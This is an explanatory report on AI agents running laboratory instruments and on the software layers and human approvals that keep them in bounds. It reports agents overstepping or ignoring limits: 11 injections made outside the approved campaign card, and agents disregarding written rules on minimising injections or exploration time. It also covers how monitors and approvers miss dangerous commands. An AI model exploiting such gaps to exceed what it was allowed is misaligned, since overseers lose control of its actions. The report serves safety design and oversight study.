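The agent proposed an experiment using chemicals available in the laboratory, and chemists reviewed it. The experiment compared six oxidant systems at four strengths each, for a total of 28 wells including four controls. People did all the physical preparation. They pipetted the liquids by hand, left the plate on a shaker for 16 hours, stopped the reactions and filtered every well into a new plate. They also added the same amount of a reference compound to each well so the analysis could correct for uneven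 dilution.

The agent took over once the plate was in the liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument. For each measurement, called an injection, the instrument draws a little liquid from one well and pumps it through a narrow column packed with fine particles. Compounds cling to the particles for different lengths of time, so they leave the column one after another. One detector records the light each compound absorbs, and a mass spectrometer gives the molecules an electric charge and sorts them by mass. The dye appears as a peak at a particular time and mass.

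An injection uses 0.2 microlitres from a well that holds nearly 2 millilitres, or about one part in 10,000. If the agent picks a useless well, the laboratory loses perhaps 15 minutes of instrument time and almost no sample. When a mistake wastes so little, asking a person to approve every injection is hard to justify.

### From a draft to a permission

The researcher first registers the plate, with a record of what each well contains, because the software will not measure an unregistered well. They then tell the agent what the campaign is for, and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the wells it may use, the instrument method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. The software checks that the instrument can run the method and then shows the draft as a card with two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny". If the researcher denies it, nothing reaches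 the instrument, and the agent can revise the draft and ask again.

The agent can start only after the researcher has approved the card and turned on a separate switch labelled "Agent execution". The researcher can turn the switch off again at any time without cancelling the campaign.

The agent then submits one well at a time. When the instrument finishes, a background program files the result and wakes the agent. The agent extracts the peaks with fixed analysis tools and records what it found. It then chooses another well, repeats a doubtful one or ends the campaign. No programmed rule determines which well it chooses. Each time it wakes, it rereads the saved records, so the campaign can continue after a server restarts.

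The agent cannot approve its own campaign, choose a well outside the approved list, exceed the budget or take the instrument from another user. It also cannot delete records or edit the log of its own tool calls. If it could edit the log, a researcher returning after several hours would have to rely on the agent's own account of what had happened.

The switch gives the agent more authority than the card shows. While it is on, the agent can also submit single injections outside any campaign and its budget. The agent made 11 of these before the researcher approved the campaign, and 20 injections during it. The researcher may have asked for each single injection in the chat, but more than a third of the agent's injections still fell outside the limits on the card.

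To intervene, a person can turn off the switch, press "Stop" to cancel what the agent is doing, or press an emergency stop. Until somebody releases it, the emergency stop blocks new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent. It doesn't interrupt an injection that has already started, which is fine for an analysis that lasts a few minutes but would be inadequate for a furnace. Nobody used the "Stop" button or the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so the trial doesn't show how well they work with a real instrument.

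### Four checks on each request

Suppose the agent asks to measure well E4. The program that runs the agent first checks that the emergency stop is off, that the researcher has enabled execution, and that the well, method and remaining budget fit the approved limits. The request then goes to the laboratory's record system, which confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the researcher may use. The record system creates a record of the measurement before the measurement joins the queue.

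A third program, on the computer that controls the instrument, reserves the instrument for this request. It has its own list of approved methods, so a bug in the agent's program alone would not let an unapproved method through. It also checks the queue length and the instrument's condition. Finally, the software checks the instrument's status immediately after submission, in case the run failed to start.

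These checks cover the agent's authority and the readiness of the equipment. None of them considers whether E4 is a sensible well to measure.

During the physical campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Why the software refused or deferred the request | Number |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
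| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Each included a reason, and the agent changed its approach. For example, when it found that execution was turned off, it posted its request in the chat for the researcher to consider.

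Most of these refusals prevented mix-ups, such as spending two injections on one well. Only the refusal in the last row stopped the agent from using the instrument before it had permission. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget, so the campaign didn't test how the software would respond to either. The total of 465 calls is also a weak basis for comparison, because the agent submitted only 31 injections and many of its other calls read or analysed data.

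### What the agent did with the plate

By the end of the campaign, 26 of the 28 wells had given usable data. The agent had concluded that the transfer to the new plate probably failed for the other two. Of its 20 campaign injections, 16 went to unmeasured wells and four were repeats.

The longest period without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If it had needed approval for each injection, it would have stopped at the first of those 13 and waited.

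Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. The best wells of the next three systems made only 7 to 8 percent as much dye as the best permanganate well, E4, and were too close to rank reliably. The wells with hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, used up nearly all the starting material, p-toluidine, but made little dye, so an agent that looked only at p-toluidine consumption would have chosen badly.

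Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and the team then made a pure sample, which gave the same signals. In the weakest wells, the agent noticed that the pattern of isotopes did not fit the dye alone. It concluded that an impurity was leaving the column at the same time as the dye, so it reported the amounts of dye in those wells as upper limits.

The best amount of permanganate is less certain. From the lowest strength to the highest, the four wells produced 30, 78, 27 and 100 percent as much dye as E4. This uneven pattern might reflect real chemistry or a pipetting error in one well. The team ran each reaction only once, and injecting the same well again can't show which explanation is right.

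About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher told the agent to measure every well. Sending a list of all the wells straight to the queue would also have covered the plate. The agent still chose the order and the repeats and interpreted the results, but the physical campaign can't show how well it chooses when it has to leave some wells out.

### Replaying the plate with fewer injections

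To test the agent's choices, Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator. When the agent selected a well, the simulator returned the file that the real instrument had already recorded for that well. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, completed 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. A campaign succeeded if the agent named E4 as the best well.

| Injections allowed | Agent named the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
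|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 campaigns | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 of 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached E4 at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. That saves nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24 injections, so it didn't cancel out the saving. The agent also never named a well as best without measuring it.

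With 12 or more injections, the agent recovered the full ranking of the six oxidants every time. But the simulator returned the same file for a given well in every campaign, so the agent could reproduce an order among the middle three that might not hold on a fresh plate.

The budget also changed how the agent searched. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and didn't reach E4 until the 21st injection, even though its instructions told it to minimise injections. E4 is the 20th well if you read the plate row by row, so the agent did no better than someone working down a list. Only one campaign had that budget, so this may not be typical. But a researcher who adds a generous margin to be safe may also be unintentionally telling the agent that it doesn't need to save injections.

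### Is seven injections good?

Random order is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Fixed rules that use the layout of the plate do much better. A chemist who measured the highest strength of every oxidant first would reach E4 by the sixth injection at the latest. One who started with the lowest strengths and then worked upwards through the best oxidant would reach it on the ninth, if they continued past the dip in the third permanganate well. The agent needed seven injections, which is between the two, so this plate gives no reason to think that it chose better than a simple rule.

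Bayesian optimisation is a tougher comparison. This standard method builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. The evidence has changed quickly. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) found in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* that classical methods consistently beat language-model agents on problems in genetics and molecular design. The agents did just as well when the researchers shuffled the results, which suggests the agents were relying on what they already knew and ignoring the experiments.

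A language model's prior knowledge can be enough when the chemistry is familiar. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) replayed six sets of reactions, much as the Toronto team did. Language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single goal. MacKnight and colleagues still recommended Bayesian optimisation for unfamiliar chemistry and for settings that vary continuously, such as volumes.

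A later physical trial gives reason to doubt that advice. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed food colouring and water to match three target colours, measured by how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Claude Opus 5, the model used in the Toronto agent, and a Bayesian optimiser each had 48 attempts per colour. The Claude agent matched the three colours on attempts 10, 23 and 11. The optimiser matched the first two on attempts 21 and 34 and never matched the third.

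The prompt called the ingredients and measurements only x and y, so the agent didn't know it was mixing colours and had to learn from the results. The optimiser started slowly because its first 12 mixtures were random, and each method had only one run per target. Even so, the trial is better evidence than the Toronto replay that this model can choose experiments well. In Toronto the agent knew which oxidants it was choosing from, and may have favoured permanganate from general knowledge. Liu and colleagues could test this by shuffling the files in their simulator, as Gupta and colleagues shuffled their results.

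### When the limits turn out to be wrong

When the researcher asked for every well, the limit on injections also went up from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so somebody wrote the new number directly into the campaign record. The software then enforced a limit that nobody had approved on a card.

The change did no harm, and the researcher who wanted it was entitled to approve it. The campaign ended after exactly 20 injections, so the extra ones weren't needed. But the software checks each request against whatever the record contains, so anyone who can edit the record can change the limit. An auditor could also find an approval for 20 injections beside a record that allows 30, with nothing on the card to explain the difference.

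Researchers often want to change a campaign once results arrive, and this one did so within half an hour. If the official way to make changes is missing or slow, people will find another. A second card showing the old limit, the new one and the reason would have taken a few seconds to approve.

Sometimes the agent is the first to discover that a campaign can't succeed within its approved limits. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a related system in which a Bayesian optimiser runs the routine experiments and the agent takes over only when something needs interpreting. One campaign aimed to make a liquid meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees, give or take one. The agent found and corrected a faulty measurement partway through, and the campaign reached 67.8 degrees. The agent then concluded that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target, and recommended a different formulation.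 It was right to stop at a recommendation, because new reagents would need a new approval.

### Nobody asks whether the chemistry is safe

The Toronto experiment mixed p-toluidine with oxidisers. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists p-toluidine as a potential carcinogen that is incompatible with oxidisers. The experiment was reasonable because each well held only about a fifth of a milligram and chemists had reviewed the design. But the four software checks would also have allowed a dangerous mixture if somebody had registered the well and approved its use.

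An automated reviewer could look for such problems before a person approves the campaign. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can do this in *ChemTriage*. They took syntheses from 34 publications and wrote three versions of the laboratory's records for each. The correct response was to approve the plan if the records supported it, ask a person if they left out a decisive fact, and reject the plan if they contradicted it.

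The best system gave the correct response in 71 of the 100 cases it completed. It wrongly approved six of the 66 plans it should have stopped. One of these called for 120.5 millilitres of a reagent with no recorded concentration. That volume was right for the intended concentration, but a weaker batch could have supplied less than half of what the reaction needed.

The system also sent 21 of 34 good plans to a person. That many referrals would be very frustrating before every injection, but a laboratory could tolerate them before a campaign, when a chemist has to read the plan anyway. The six wrong approvals are more worrying, because a chemist may read a plan less carefully after seeing that the software has approved it.

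Hazards will matter more if the agent's choices start new reactions. Liu and colleagues want to extend the system so that the agent chooses the next condition and a person or a machine prepares it. A wrong choice could then waste reagents or create a dangerous mixture, whereas now it only takes up 15 minutes on an analyser. A list of approved wells would no longer be enough, because the wells would not exist when the researcher approved the campaign. The card would have to specify which chemicals the agent may combine, in what amounts and at what temperatures, and a chemist would have to judge combinations that nobody had yet proposed.

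## What stands between an agent's request and the machine?

The limits on a campaign card matter only if something enforces them. The weakest protection is to write the limits into the agent's prompt, and the strongest is to build equipment that physically cannot exceed them. Four other kinds fall in between. A protection is strong if nothing the agent believes or writes can get around it. The Toronto software combines several kinds, but they are easier to judge one at a time, starting with the weakest.

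Suppose an agent asks a pipetting robot to add 200 microlitres of buffer to a well that holds 360. The agent is treating the well as empty, but it added 250 microlitres there this morning. If the robot carries out the request, 90 microlitres will spill and may spoil the neighbouring samples.

| Layer | What it stops | What it misses | Does it work if the model reasons wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
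| Instruction in the prompt | Actions that the model recognises as forbidden | Whatever the model overlooks | No |
| Restricted commands | Commands that are not on the list | Bad uses of a listed command | Yes |
| Validation of a structured request | Missing, malformed or out-of-range values | Facts that are not in the request | Yes |
| Simulation before execution | Spills, collisions, empty wells | Physical effects that the simulator leaves out | Yes, if its record of the equipment is right |
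| Limits in the device driver | Settings beyond the device's limits | The sample and its history | Yes |
| Hardware interlock | One dangerous physical state | Everything else | Yes, even if all the software fails |

### Telling the agent to ask

Le Cong, the Stanford professor who wants AI to handle routine execution, suggests telling agents that any action outside the protocol needs a person's approval. This instruction takes one sentence and works with any equipment. It can also cover situations nobody thought to program, because a language model, unlike a fixed program, has some idea of what "outside the protocol" means. Models often do ask for approval, as QuEra found when its laser experiments sat paused all night waiting for an answer.

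The instruction works only if the model notices when it applies. At Genentech, Claude mistook the bubbles for a software bug, and it may not have seen retrying a failed step as a departure from the protocol. The agent with the full well has even less reason to ask, because it believes the well is empty and adding buffer to an empty well is part of the protocol.

Agents also break rules that clearly apply. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored written rules on how long to explore, and in one Toronto simulation the agent ignored an instruction to minimise injections, though nobody was trying to mislead the agents in either case. On a long run, the harness may also summarise the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory, and the summary can omit a rule from the first message.

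Cong's sentence is still worth including because it should reduce the number of bad requests that reach the other layers, but a laboratory shouldn't count it as a limit.

### A short list of commands

A firmer approach is to give the agent only commands that an engineer has already reviewed. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Singapore that works this way. An engineer writes a driver for each machine, and each of its public commands does one thing, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. The agent can browse a catalogue of these commands, while the connection details and any unsafe internal operations stay private.

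The agent arranges these commands into a protocol. PUDA checks that each command exists and has the inputs it needs, and that the values are of the right type and within the allowed range. A program near the instrument then runs the driver's code. The agent can choose "dispense" and supply a volume, but it can't change the dispensing code during an experiment. A coding agent may help write a driver between experiments, provided the new code goes through review before anyone uses it.

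The advantage is that the engineer reads the code once, when no experiment is waiting, instead of a new script for every request. But the agent can still do whatever the broadest command allows, so a list of ten harmless commands and one that runs any script restricts very little.

This layer doesn't catch the full well because dispensing is a normal operation for a pipetting robot and 200 microlitres is an ordinary volume. Ren and colleagues write that PUDA cannot certify that the chemistry is safe or guarantee the safety of every possible command, and they leave those jobs to interlocks, laboratory procedures and people. Laboratories have used PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements, but the paper doesn't report how many bad requests PUDA refused.

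### Checking the whole plan

Two commands can each be valid but wrong together. In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose checking the complete workflow before any of it runs. The 18 experts they interviewed at ten industrial research organisations wanted to describe their goals in ordinary language but have the resulting computations run the same way every time.

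One proposal separates "conversational authority" from "execution authority". The model can interpret a request, suggest options and ask what the user meant, but to make anything happen, it has to fill in a structured form. A schema, a machine-readable description of a valid form, specifies the fields, the permitted values and how the steps depend on each other. The workflow is checked against the schema, and nothing runs if any part fails.

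Such a check could have caught the North Carolina agent that mixed colours without first fetching a beaker, if the schema required a container before a mixing step. It could also catch the overfilled well if both dispenses were in the same workflow and a rule added up the volumes. But the agent filled the well this morning in a different workflow, and the new request contains no record of it.

Strickland and colleagues designed this for computational work and haven't yet tested it. They compared 20 existing systems and found none that combined free conversation with strict execution. Language models scored the systems and mostly agreed with each other, but they could have shared the same misjudgements. Strickland and colleagues also point out that a perfectly repeatable workflow can still be scientifically wrong.

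Another design limits what the model does. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model produces only a structured statement of what the scientist wants, and ordinary code generates the workflow. The model can misunderstand the question, but it can't insert an odd step into the workflow. The company Potato divides the work similarly for laboratory robots. Its language model proposes experiments, while deterministic software calculates volumes, plans transfers and arranges the robot's deck. Ryan Kosai, its chief technology officer, told Buntz (2026), in *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, that being 95 percent right about volumes can invalidate a whole experiment. Kosai is describing his own product, but his concern is plausible, because at that accuracy about five transfers would be wrong on a plate with 96.

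### Rehearsing the command

The software needs a record of what happened this morning to catch the overfilled well. Google's VERID keeps this record in a digital twin, a continuously updated software model of the equipment. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), the twin tracks the position of everything on the robot's deck, the type and amount of liquid in each well, and the number of pipette tips left. The record persists from one set of commands to the next.

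Before the robot moves, VERID copies the twin and runs the agent's commands on the copy, skipping the waiting times. It refuses commands that would overfill a well, draw from an empty one, pipette into a plate with its lid on or crash the robot. It checks the commands again against the live record just before sending them. In supervised runs, an operator's approval applies only to the exact script that passed, so the agent can't change the script afterwards.

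VERID would refuse the request to add 200 microlitres to the well, even though the agent believes the well is empty. The well already has 250 microlitres on record, so the addition would bring the total to 450, which exceeds its capacity of 360.

In one real trial, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres, but the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips. A person approving "mix the trough" would have been very unlikely to notice a difference of 0.8 millimetres.

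But the twin can be wrong about the physical world. In another trial, some tips pressed against the bottom of their wells and released no dye until the robot lifted them. A record based only on the commands would have shown normal dispenses. If a student tops up a well by hand and doesn't tell the software, VERID could approve an overflow. Delley and colleagues also describe rules against dangerous chemical combinations, but they ran all three trials with food colouring and water, which could not test those rules.

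### Limits that belong to the device

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard moves the protection closer to the machine. A device's owner can add facts to its driver that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing them in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions. Anthropic says the driver then uses this information to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced". An agent can read the file before operating an unfamiliar device.

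Every command to a device has to pass through its driver, whether the agent uses the Model Context Protocol, a command line or a script that it wrote itself. This gives a limit in the driver a big advantage over a check higher up. A working limit should therefore apply to every adjustment inside a script like Claude's laser alignment, even if nobody has read the script.

Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the driver enforces the limits or who can change them. This matters because a limit that exists only in the reference file is just another instruction for the model to read. The limits are also only as accurate as the owner's knowledge. If the owner tells the interviewing agent that a heater is safe to 200 °C when the tubing attached to it melts at 150 °C, the driver will enforce the wrong limit.

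Drivers usually contain detailed information about their own device but very little about the experiment. A robot's driver would reject a volume larger than the robot's pipette tips can hold, but 200 microlitres is easily within that limit. If the simulator hadn't stopped the request that would have overfilled the well, the driver would probably have accepted it.

### Boundaries that depend on what is happening

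A fixed limit can be too crude, because the same command may be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. For example, heating a vessel by 3 °C a minute is safe at low temperatures but becomes risky as the vessel nears its maximum. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework from researchers at several Chinese institutions, proposes limits that account for current conditions.

The framework starts with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car's domain might be motorways in dry weather. *Safe-SDL* defines a laboratory's domain as a list of inequalities that must all hold, covering things such as temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of chemicals.

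To keep the equipment inside these boundaries, the framework uses a control barrier function, h, which measures the distance to the boundary. It is positive when the equipment is safe and zero at the edge. A common rule is that h must never shrink faster than a fixed fraction, γ, of its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

For a vessel with a maximum of 80 °C, h could be 80 − T, where T is its temperature. If only the heater affects the temperature and raises it by u degrees a minute, the rule becomes:

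u ≤ γ·(80 − T)

With γ set to 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm the vessel by up to 4 °C a minute at 40 °C, 1 °C a minute at 70 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If an agent requests 3 °C a minute, the controller allows it at 40 °C. At 70 °C, the controller cuts the rate to 1 °C a minute, the closest permitted rate. The agent doesn't need to know that its request was changed or understand why.

The calculation is only as accurate as its equations. Suppose that at 70 °C the reaction starts to add 2 °C a minute. The correct response is to cool the vessel by at least 1 °C a minute. A controller whose equations leave out the reaction would keep heating, and the temperature would rise by 3 °C a minute. If the cooling system is too weak, there may be no safe command.

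*Safe-SDL* combines established mathematics with untested proposals. Control theorists had already proved that a barrier function keeps a system inside its boundary, provided that the equations and sensors are accurate and the equipment can respond strongly enough. *Safe-SDL* applies this result to laboratories, but it reports no trial of the complete framework and leaves deployment results to later versions. It cites tests in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. These tests are a good reason to want such a framework, but they can't show that it works.

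*Safe-SDL* also describes a rescue it calls "documented", in which a planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once, a simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the planner switched to adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper names no laboratory, date or reaction, so the rescue is better read as an illustration. The framework's procedure for each command is also a proposal, in which the software would log the request, lock the equipment, simulate the action, check the result, run it and confirm the outcome. VERID already does several of these things, so at least that part looks practical.

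### Protection without software

Some safety devices work even when every computer is off. *Safe-SDL* describes pressure vessels with a relief valve or a rupture disk, a thin barrier that bursts at a set pressure. Either one lets the gas out before the vessel explodes, regardless of what the agent requested or the controller did. Electrical interlocks can similarly cut the power to a laser when somebody opens its enclosure.

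Some processes are so fast that their safeguards have to work without a person. One method of making materials heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, before anyone could press stop. The safest design limits the energy available to the process from the start.

Hardware protection is also blunt. A rupture disk may save everyone in the room and still ruin the experiment, whether or not the sample can be replaced. For many ordinary mistakes, there is no such device. The wells in a 360-microlitre plate don't have relief valves, so if the agent's request to overfill one reached the hardware, the best remaining protection would be a tray to catch the spill.

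Only the simulator, one of the six layers, kept the well from being overfilled, and it isn't the strongest layer. The layers closest to the machine are hard to get around partly because they are simple, but their simplicity also means they use little information about the experiment. A laboratory therefore can't make up for a missing simulator with a better interlock.

### When layers share a mistake

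*Safe-SDL* argues that several independent layers prevent any single failure from causing harm. If three layers each miss one unsafe request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one unsafe request in a thousand gets past all three.

These checks are hard to keep independent. Suppose the validator, the simulator and the final check before dispatch all look up the well's volume in the same record. If a student has topped up the well without updating that record, all three will approve a request that overflows it, so three checks are no better than one. The Toronto system's second list of approved methods would not help either if the same person had put the same bad method on both lists.

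A camera image of the liquid or the plate's weight on a balance gives a more independent check, because it measures what is in the well instead of looking up what should be there. These instruments can fail too, but their readings won't become wrong, as a database entry does, when a student pipettes liquid without recording it.

### A request that passes every layer

After VERID's simulator refused to lower eight tips into the trough, the agent used seven to mix the concentrated dye and left the eighth dry. It then used all eight to transfer samples. Every command was on the list, every volume was reasonable and nothing would collide or overflow, so the robot ran the commands.

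The seven wet tips had a film of concentrated dye on their inner walls, which washed into the wells during later mixing. Each of those wells received about 4.9 microlitres more dye than the intended 12, or 41 percent too much. The eighth tip had delivered the right amount, but it looked faulty because its readings were much lower than the others'. If the dye had been a drug, seven rows of the plate would have received the wrong dose.

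The agent did well to find the cause. When it repeated the mixing with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, the low reading moved to the first tip, which showed that the eighth tip wasn't broken. But the agent discovered this from the measurements, after the robot had already made the mistake. The safety check had even contributed to the mistake, since the agent left one tip dry only because the simulator had correctly refused to lower all eight.

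Poor mixing can do more damage. In another trial by Delley and colleagues, each step of a dilution was supposed to halve the concentration. Because the robot pipetted at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye had settled, most dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker per step. Over 11 steps, a factor of 1.45 dilutes a dye about 60 times instead of the planned 2,000 or so. The agent suspected the mixing, but a person had to watch the video to see what the pipette tips were doing.

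### A screen that seemed to improve

An experiment can be safe to run and still measure the wrong thing. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's screening campaign, in which agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a protein. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. In each of three rounds, the agents proposed roughly 1,000 strands, and researchers mixed the strands with magnetic beads coated in protein, washed away the loose DNA and sequenced what remained.

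Tests on bare beads and on other proteins showed that the second round had done worse than the first. The share of strands that were at least twice as common after the test as before it nearly doubled, from 6.5 to 12.4 percent. But after correction for sticking to the beads, the success rate of new myoglobin designs fell from 10.2 to 3.7 percent. Of the 89 strands that bound to a protein in the comparison, 72 bound to something other than myoglobin, so only 19 percent were specific to the target, down from 75 percent in the first round.

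The agents had favoured a compact fold called a G-quadruplex, which stuck to almost anything. An agent worked this out from the sequencing data without help from the researchers. For the third round the agents moved most of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and specificity recovered to 72 percent while the success rate rose to 34 percent. Cutts and colleagues ran no comparison with a simpler method or with agents that received no feedback, so it is uncertain how much the agents' reasoning contributed.

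VERID's command checks had no part in this. 张 describes robots running the cycle, but according to the paper, people did the bench work. If robots had done it, there would have been no reason for any of the six layers to stop the second round, because the strands were ordinary DNA and the transfers were safe.

Simulating the biology wouldn't have solved the problem either. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 computational scores on the third round's designs, and most were no better than chance at picking out the myoglobin binders. A group of 25 designs that one structure predictor had rated highly contained no binders.

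Software could also have checked the agents' DNA orders. The researchers placed these orders as the agents wrote them, without vetting individual sequences, although according to 张, Google emphasises that people still need to review sequences. Delley and colleagues propose extending VERID to flag protocols that make new DNA and send them for biosecurity screening, but they haven't yet demonstrated this.

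Laboratories can turn some scientific lessons into rules. A schema could now reject any binding screen that lacks a bare-bead control, just as VERID prevents a well from being overfilled. But somebody has to know about a problem before they can write a rule against it, and a new experiment may go wrong in a way nobody has seen.

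## Do the people who approve actions catch the errors?

Rules can't anticipate every mistake, so laboratories rely on people to catch the ones that get past the software. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people often fail at this. She studied industrial plants where automatic controllers did the routine work and an operator took over when something went wrong. She argued that automation can make the operator's remaining job harder, because it takes away the easy parts and the practice that came with them.

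### How supervising a machine changes the supervisor

Physical skills and knowledge both fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a year may be a beginner again, and will have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge noted that the people supervising the automated plants of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

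Supervisors also lose track of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A graduate student woken at three in the morning by a request from the laboratory has only that request and whatever is on the screen.

Watching all the time isn't a realistic alternative. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and respond whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Citing his work, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

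Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. All participants had instruments that were always accurate and showed everything they needed, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, participants who had it were more likely to miss the event than those with only instruments. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when the instruments contradicted it. The results suggest that the aid made people check their instruments less.

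If an agent proposes to dispense ten times the usual volume, a chemist whose vigilance has declined may not notice, and one with automation bias may notice but assume that the agent has a reason.

General distrust of AI may not prevent either problem, because someone who worries about AI inventing facts can still skim approval requests after reading dozens in an afternoon. Da Silva and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers with that worry rose from 51 to 64 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share using AI rose from 45 to 62 percent.

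Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator who has to check it is poorly placed to judge those decisions. In one study she cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

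Programmers have approved far more agent actions than chemists have, so the best recent data come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97 percent and suggested that many users approve by reflex.

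Reviewers may well catch the errors, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they do. Suppose one request in 100 is wrong. A careful reviewer might refuse that one and two others that seem unnecessary, while a careless reviewer might refuse three at random. Both approve 97 percent, but the careless reviewer will usually let the wrong one through. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were wrong.

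Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, whereas few people would have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

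Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where a mistake can't spread, but nobody reviewed the agent's individual commands before they ran.

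Experienced users seem to move from approving actions towards supervising the agent. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises an earlier Anthropic study, use of automatic approval rose from about 20 percent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent among those with at least 750. The interruption rate also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

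Other explanations are less flattering. Interruptions might rise even if people were no more alert, because someone who no longer sees prompts can object only by interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably those for whom the agent has worked well. According to an excerpt from the study reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), some users may simply be changing a default setting to suit themselves. Neither the approvals nor the interruptions show how many errors people caught.

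### A dangerous command in disguise

To test whether approvers catch errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional software testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

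Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second language model, called a classifier, screens the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

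Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like the decline Mackworth found. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Auto mode's steady rate does make it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise.

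Even the people who had seen few prompts caught only 17 percent of the dangerous commands, which is also worrying. They had less reason to be careful than they would at work, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. A chemist with their own samples on the robot would probably do better. But these commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, and many laboratory errors are much harder to recognise.

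Anthropic makes Claude Code and published the experiment to support a change to the product, so an independent replication would be valuable. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier wrongly refused in this experiment. That number matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

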